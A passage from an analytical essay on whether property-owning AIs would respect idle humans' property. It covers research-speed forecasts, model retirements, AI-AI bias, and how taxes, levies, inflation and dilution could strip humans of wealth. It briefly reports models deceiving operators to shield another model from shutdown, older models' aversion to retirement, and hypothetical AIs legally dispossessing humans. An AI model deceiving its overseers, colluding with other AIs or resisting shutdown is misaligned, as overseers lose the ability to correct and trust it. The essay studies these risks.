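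At OpenAI, agents also do much more of the research than they did at the start of the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

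Some forecasters expect one sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. They now think AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people treat full superintelligence in that year as the normal expectation.

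These forecasts change a lot. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that less than a year earlier, the same group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. A group whose forecast shifts so far in both directions within a year is clearly responding to thin evidence, although the newer forecast does rest on better data.

None of this measures *r*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers had growing supplies of chips and data, and people still chose what to work on, so the speed-up does not show that AIs could sustain it with a fixed supply. It does make it much more likely that AIs will soon do nearly all the research, which has to happen before *r* can matter in the way Davidson and Eth describe. Assadi's 5–10% now looks low. But an explosion need not produce a single AI without rivals. Two companies report rapid gains at once, which is some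 reason to think that several kinds of AI would advance together.

Even then, very fast AI progress would weaken Assadi's argument, because it relies on a long period in which AIs are still worse than people at some tasks. During that period, AIs and people would work together, and AIs would come to depend on the same property system that people use.

AIs' abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. Even so, if Lifland and colleagues are right, the period of working together may be nearly over, and AIs have owned nothing during it. They could become able to take the couple's farm before any of them had bought a warehouse, so they would have very little property of their own to protect.

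### How developers treat old models

Present models do become obsolete. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, as retired in June 2026, and Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, as retired in August 2026. The earliest retirement dates for newer models suggest that Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, or about one every two months. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), OpenAI will withdraw the original GPT-5, released in August 2025, from its service for developers on 11 December. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from the start of December.

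An AI that knew this record should expect something better to replace it. But the record may overstate how quickly an AI that owned itself would become idle. Anthropic retires models largely to free computing capacity for new ones, since the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Some customers still want the old models, and an accounting AI that paid for its own computers could keep serving such customers for years.

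It is also unclear whether a newer Claude replaces an older one or is the same AI after an upgrade. Anthropic calls the newer model a replacement, but a customer may barely notice the difference. How much an AI feared for its property would depend partly on which description it accepted and on whether a court would let the new model keep the old one's savings.

Anthropic has begun to provide for retired models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before they retire and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users.

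Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, received much more. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter when it asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections." Staff agreed to post its essays every week for at least three months, without editing them. Opus 3 is now something like a pensioner, but it depends entirely on goodwill, much as Hume's weaker creatures keep their possessions only by permission. Anthropic chose it partly because many users and researchers loved it, and has not promised to treat other models the same way.

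Developers also have reasons to make AIs less afraid of being replaced. Anthropic regards resistance to shutdown as a safety risk and says that training models to see retirement more positively is part of the solution. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the research lab Anima Labs, presents evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight dislikes this trend and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them.

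Whatever the cause, a model that is content to be replaced may not defend humans out of fear of replacement. It could still care about its property, though. An AI might accept being shut down but want its savings to keep buying paperclips, or funding a hospital, long afterward. The present evidence is about whether models want to keep running, and we can infer almost nothing from it about whether they would want to keep their property.

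### Whom today's models favour

Even if AIs last, own property and expect to be outclassed, they would still have to see idle humans as being in the position they will later be in themselves to side with them for that reason. If AIs already tended to favour one another, they could more easily treat humans as a separate group.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between offers described either by people or by a language model. The offers were consumer products, scientific papers and films. GPT-4 preferred its own descriptions 89% of the time for products and 78% for papers. Thirteen human assistants preferred them only 36% of the time for products and 61% for papers, so better writing doesn't seem to fully explain the model's preference. If such models chose what to buy, a seller who wrote her own advertisements would lose business to one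 who had a model write them.

Nobody told the models who had written what, so this bias worked through style and doesn't show any loyalty to other AIs. The couple outside Lyon could probably avoid it by having a model write their letters. A later experiment on hiring by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) also makes the bias look less like solidarity among AIs. Models preferred CVs they had written themselves to CVs written by people or by other models. An applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. If AIs with property kept such a preference, a stranger's model might be as biased against the accounting AI as against the couple.

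Models sometimes protect each other more directly. Researchers at the University of California reported in 2026 that several leading models would deceive their operators to save another model from shutdown, without being asked. Such behavior could help idle AIs more than idle humans. But the models had no property at stake, and models that protect each other might also protect threatened people.

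Fear of losing their own property would matter less if AIs valued following rules in itself. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, much as Assadi does, that most AIs would obey the law if it let them own property and trade. A critic replied that people rarely look for clever ways to break rules because nearly all of them strongly want to fit into their culture. Powerful AIs may not want this, the critic said, and might consider breaking any rule if they could gain by it. If the critic is right, AIs would keep a rule protecting idle owners only as long as most of them expected to need it.

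Experiments with groups of models offer some evidence on whether such a rule could pass from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of a model play a game in which each could give money to another, who received twice the amount given. Players could see how their partners had treated others. After each generation, the richest half survived, and new players wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only a little, and those of GPT-4o became less generous. When players could also pay to punish others, the Claude groups did better still.

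All three models are long out of date, and more capable models do not necessarily cooperate more. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models contribute to a common fund and pay to reward or punish each other. Models trained to reason at length often contributed less than simpler ones. The experiments show that AIs can develop a habit of cooperation and pass it on, but whether they do depends on the model.

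The kind of cooperation that developed among the Claude players would not help the couple much. Players gave to partners who had been generous to others, which encouraged giving by everyone who had something to give. A player with nothing to give would have earned no reputation for generosity, and could have expected very little from others under the rules that the most successful groups developed. The game also had no retirement. The poorest half of each generation disappeared, and the survivors had no reason to imagine themselves in the same position.

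## Taxes, dilution and other losses that set no precedent

The couple outside Lyon could lose their farm without anyone seizing it if they failed to pay a tax. They already pay a yearly tax on their land, and few people would call that theft. If AIs raised it until no human could pay, the couple's deed would stay valid until the farm was lawfully sold.

### A tax on land and atoms

In 2026, a critic on LessWrong asked Roko Mijic how humans would afford to live among AIs keen on taxing land, when an ordinary flat has room for several hundred server racks. The critic added that AIs might even tax atoms, and that the carbon in a human body earns nothing for an AI economy. Mijic answered that humans could buy gold or a fund such as QQQ, which holds large Nasdaq-listed companies. He expected land taxes to rise more slowly than these investments, and pointed out that people don't have to produce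 anything to benefit from growth.

The critic agreed that this would work if the rules stayed the same, but doubted that 8 trillion AIs doing all the work would keep those rules for 8 billion idle humans, because the AIs could do better by voting for taxes so high that humans died out. Mijic replied that this would not be worth it, because others could then do the same to the AIs. He thinks firm property rights last when nobody knows who will be powerful later, and when owners either dislike risk or gain a lot from investment, trade and specialisation. The critic thought this might be their main point of disagreement and asked how much dislike of risk and how much gain from trade would be needed, but Mijic gave no figures.

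This land tax goes back to Henry George, an American writer of the late nineteenth century. Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* explains that he wanted to tax the whole value of land but not the buildings on it. People who used their land productively could afford the tax, but nobody could get rich just by holding land. Economists from Milton Friedman to Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed the idea because the supply of land is fixed, so taxing it cannot reduce production. This weakens the couple's position, because much of the case against seizing their farm is that frightened owners would stop working and investing, and a land tax need not have that effect.

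Suppose the farm earns €40,000 a year from wheat, while a data centre would pay €400,000 a year for the site. A full land tax would be €400,000 a year, so the couple would have to leave. They could not sell the land for much either, because the buyer would owe the same tax. If investors want a 5% return, land that rents for *R* a year and loses a share *t* of that rent to tax is worth (1 − *t*)*R*/0.05. The site would therefore be worth €8 million with no tax, €800,000 with a 90% tax and nothing with a full one. The couple would lose the land's entire value as soon as everyone was sure a full tax was coming.

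Such a rule doesn't mention any group, but it can work as an exclusion line because humans always need food, water, air and somewhere to live, while an idle AI needs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive that weighs less than a paperback. An AI that owned itself could switch off for ten years and let its shares grow.

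### Which taxes idle AIs would oppose

Mijic's reply works well against an annual levy on all wealth. Suppose an owner's wealth grows by 5% each year and the levy then takes 6% of the total. The wealth changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 a year, which leaves about 40% after 70 years. Without the levy, it would grow thirtyfold. If the couple also spent 2% of their wealth every year, they would have about 10% left. An idle AI would pay the levy at the same rate as the couple.

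Whether AIs would vote for the levy depends on how long they expect to work. Suppose working AIs own 75% of all wealth, idle AIs own 20% and humans own 5%. Everyone pays 6% of their wealth each year, and the working AIs share the revenue in proportion to what they own. Working AIs then gain 2% of their wealth a year, while idle AIs and humans lose 6%. If an AI's wealth stays roughly constant and it cares equally about every year, it gains overall only if it will spend more than three quarters of its future at work. AIs that expect short careers and long retirements would therefore oppose the levy, while those that never expect to be idle would support it, as might very impatient ones.

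Other taxes would separate idle AIs from humans more effectively.

| Tax | How an idle AI could avoid it | Would idle AIs oppose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual levy on all wealth | It couldn't | Yes |
| Full tax on land value | By selling its land before others expect the tax | Those that still own land |
| Charge on food, farmland or clean air | By not needing any | Few would |
| Charge on energy used | By switching off most of the time | Those that want to keep running |
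| Tax on estates at death | By not dying | Only those that want to leave wealth to a successor |

The tax on estates may be the most dangerous to humans, because it already exists and sounds fair. France takes up to 45% of what parents leave to their children. If AIs raised the rate to 100% and stopped people giving their property away beforehand, nearly everything living humans own would pass to the state within about a century, while an AI that expected to run forever would pay nothing.

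Mijic could answer that old AIs waste resources too. If the accounting AI runs on ten-year-old chips, it probably uses far more electricity than its successor for the same work, so it should be wary of any principle that resources belong with whoever uses them best. A commenter on *Why Georgism Lost Its Popularity* expects suburban homeowners to be the main opponents of land taxes, because they have many votes and their homes are all their wealth. The couple would be safer if many AIs also had votes and most of their savings invested in warehouses. AIs that kept their savings in shares would have less reason to object to land taxes.

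A constitutional ban on new taxes would protect the couple, but it could leave humans who own nothing to starve. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that the legal system must survive for humans to keep their shares and for governments to tax AIs to pay everyone an income. A society that can tax AIs could also tax humans.

A commenter on Hanson's blog suggested guaranteeing every human air, water, food and shelter, arguing that this would prevent extinction more reliably than property law. AIs might have more interest in a broader rule that exempted whatever any owner needed to survive, including electricity. They would still notice that keeping a human alive costs much more than storing an AI on a drive.

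### Levies and inflation

Governments have sometimes taken a large part of everyone's wealth at once and promised not to do it again. Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) examines such one-time taxes, which governments usually propose to pay off public debt. In theory, even if the government cannot guarantee that a levy will be the last, it need not discourage later saving if it responds to an emergency of a kind that people had anticipated, that outsiders can verify and that the government does not control. AIs that wanted to tax humans without alarming other owners would therefore do well to wait for a real crisis.

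In practice, Eichengreen found serious obstacles. According to the International Monetary Fund's summary of his survey, quoted in *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021), lost credibility was less notable than the failure to reduce debt. Parliaments debated the levies for so long that owners had time to avoid them or move their money abroad. Delay would help AIs more than humans, because AIs could probably rearrange their property within hours of hearing about a levy, while the couple could not move their farm at all.

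*Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of the levy that France imposed in 1945, adds that Eichengreen mostly ignored levies after the Second World War, apart from Japan's. Under American occupation, Japan took between 25% and 90% of fortunes above a threshold. The most important omission was West Germany's *Lastenausgleich*, or equalisation of burdens. A 1952 law charged owners half of what they had held in June 1948, after certain allowances, to compensate people who had lost their homes and property in the war. Owners could pay over about thirty years, so many paid out of income without having to sell anything.

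West German output more than doubled during the 1950s, so a levy of half of people's property need not destroy confidence. But the growth that helped owners pay the levy might have happened anyway, and the owners were still working and could vote. They could also see that the money went to fellow citizens who had lost everything. AIs that taxed idle humans for their own benefit would find it harder to present the tax as fair, though other AIs might not care about fairness if they never expected to pay such a tax themselves.

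Inflation can take wealth without a tax law. In Japan, according to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, prices rose to more than 300 times their prewar level, so a bond that still paid what it promised had lost over 99% of its buying power. In Germany, a dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. This inflation made war bonds worthless and wiped out mortgages, which ruined savers, while people who had borrowed to buy farms or factories gained. Investors in New York still rushed to buy a new German government loan in October 1924, although it was payable in dollars.

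The couple own land and shares, so inflation would not ruin them, but it would hurt humans who lived on pensions or bonds with fixed payments. An idle AI with money in bonds would lose just as much, but AIs could avoid this by moving their savings into shares as soon as they saw inflation coming. If they did this faster than humans, a central bank run by AIs could wipe out human savings without harming many AIs.

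### Land that counted as unused

European colonisers often justified taking land with a rule about how people ought to use it. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that every nation had a duty to cultivate its land. He thought peoples who lived by hunting or herding took up more land than they needed, and could not complain if more industrious nations settled on part of it. Thomas Jefferson's plan for the tribes relied on a similar idea, although he meant to pay them something. Britain colonised Australia without treaties, largely as if nobody owned the land, and Australia's High Court rejected that doctrine only in 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*.

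Supporters of the rule that land belongs to whoever cultivates it applied it selectively. English nobles kept deer parks and grouse moors without fear that a hardworking farmer would claim them, while the Cherokees took up European farming and lost their land anyway. AIs could similarly decide that land belonged to whoever used it most efficiently, and enforce this only against humans. An obsolete AI with a half-empty warehouse should worry about the rule as written, but it would worry less after watching courts ignore other AIs' half-empty warehouses for fifty years.

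England did something similar at home. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, which turned about a fifth of the country from open fields and commons into private plots. Villagers who could prove a legal right usually received some land or money, but those who had grazed a cow only by custom often got nothing.

Another critic in the 2025 LessWrong debate about *The Problem* brought up enclosure and expected clever AIs to dispossess most humans legally, through advertising, small print and lobbying. An opponent replied that enclosure probably helped raise farm output, and that England went on to lead the industrial revolution, with large gains for every class. The critic answered that most of the peasants who lost their land stayed poor until they died. Both may be right, which is a serious problem for the argument about obsolescence, because large landowners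 could take part in enclosure without making their own estates less secure, and the economy did not collapse.

### Shrinking shares and bad bargains

The couple's stake in the shipping company could lose value even if the company did well. Suppose the company is worth €100 million and has 100 shares, one of which belongs to the couple. If it sells 25 new shares to AIs for €1 million each, it becomes worth €125 million and the couple lose nothing. If it gives the AIs those shares for free, the couple's share falls in value from €1 million to €800,000. This is called dilution, and it can be hard to tell from ordinary business, since many companies pay their staff partly in shares. A company that gave away new shares worth 3% of the existing total each year would reduce the couple's stake by 87% in 70 years.

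An idle AI shareholder would lose at the same rate, so it would have good reason to join the couple in opposing this. EU law gives shareholders in public companies first refusal on new shares sold for cash, but a large enough majority of votes can waive that right. AIs with such a majority could waive it and then compensate one another through other contracts.

Investors often tolerate dilution that hurts somebody else. In 2005 Facebook issued new shares that cut the stake of Eduardo Saverin, one of its founders, from about a third to under a tenth. He sued and the company settled, and other investors kept investing.

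Humans might also keep every share they own and still be left behind. Another LessWrong participant told Mijic that today's companies might not matter in the distant future, and that humans might have no way to invest in the ones that did. Mijic expected better index funds to solve this, but they would do so only if the new companies sold shares to the public. A company that chose its investors privately would take nothing from the couple and would give other owners no cause for alarm.

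People could also agree to bad bargains. Simon Lermen warns in *On Owning Galaxies* that an advanced AI could find some legally binding way to get people to sign away all their property. In an exchange about AI and insurance, one participant suggested that landowners rent their land to AIs and never sell it. The other doubted that people would refuse a very convincing offer.

To counter this sort of danger, Mijic proposes that each human have a faithful AI agent with a legal duty to act in that person's interests. Such an agent could protect the couple from most swindles, if they could check that it was loyal. Weaker AIs might support strict laws against fraud because stronger ones could cheat them too. But they would have much less reason to object to a sale in which the couple understood the terms and chose badly.

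### Taking a tenth at a time

Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation, and he expects smaller losses to continue. When Filan asked whether humans might lose something like 10% of their property in a war, Assadi said this was a lot more likely if AIs had no property rights. If AIs did have property rights, he saw little reason for a war, since they would end up with most property anyway.

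For an AI that values every dollar equally, a small seizure is no more tempting than a large one if each sets a precedent for seizures of its own size. Taking a tenth of human property brings a tenth of the gain from taking all of it, and the AI risks losing a tenth of its own property later. The size of the seizure matters more to a cautious AI, which fears ruin much more than a small loss. The table shows how much a seizure would have to raise the chance that the AI is robbed after it becomes idle for the AI to oppose it. It assumes that the AI values wealth by its logarithm, and makes the same assumptions about the future as the section on pensions.

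| Human share of wealth | AIs take everything, and later take 90% from idle AIs | AIs take a tenth, and later take a tenth from idle AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 7% |
| 20% | 13% | 33% |
| 40% | 31% | 85% |

Caution therefore protects humans much less against small losses than against total ones. A careful AI that would never risk a revolution might still vote to take a tenth of what humans own, and 22 such votes, each taking a tenth of what they have left, would leave humans with less than a tenth of what they started with. AIs that foresaw the whole series would have more reason to resist the first vote, but once everyone accepts that some tax is legitimate, there is no obvious rate at which to oppose any further increase. The top rate of the American federal income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.
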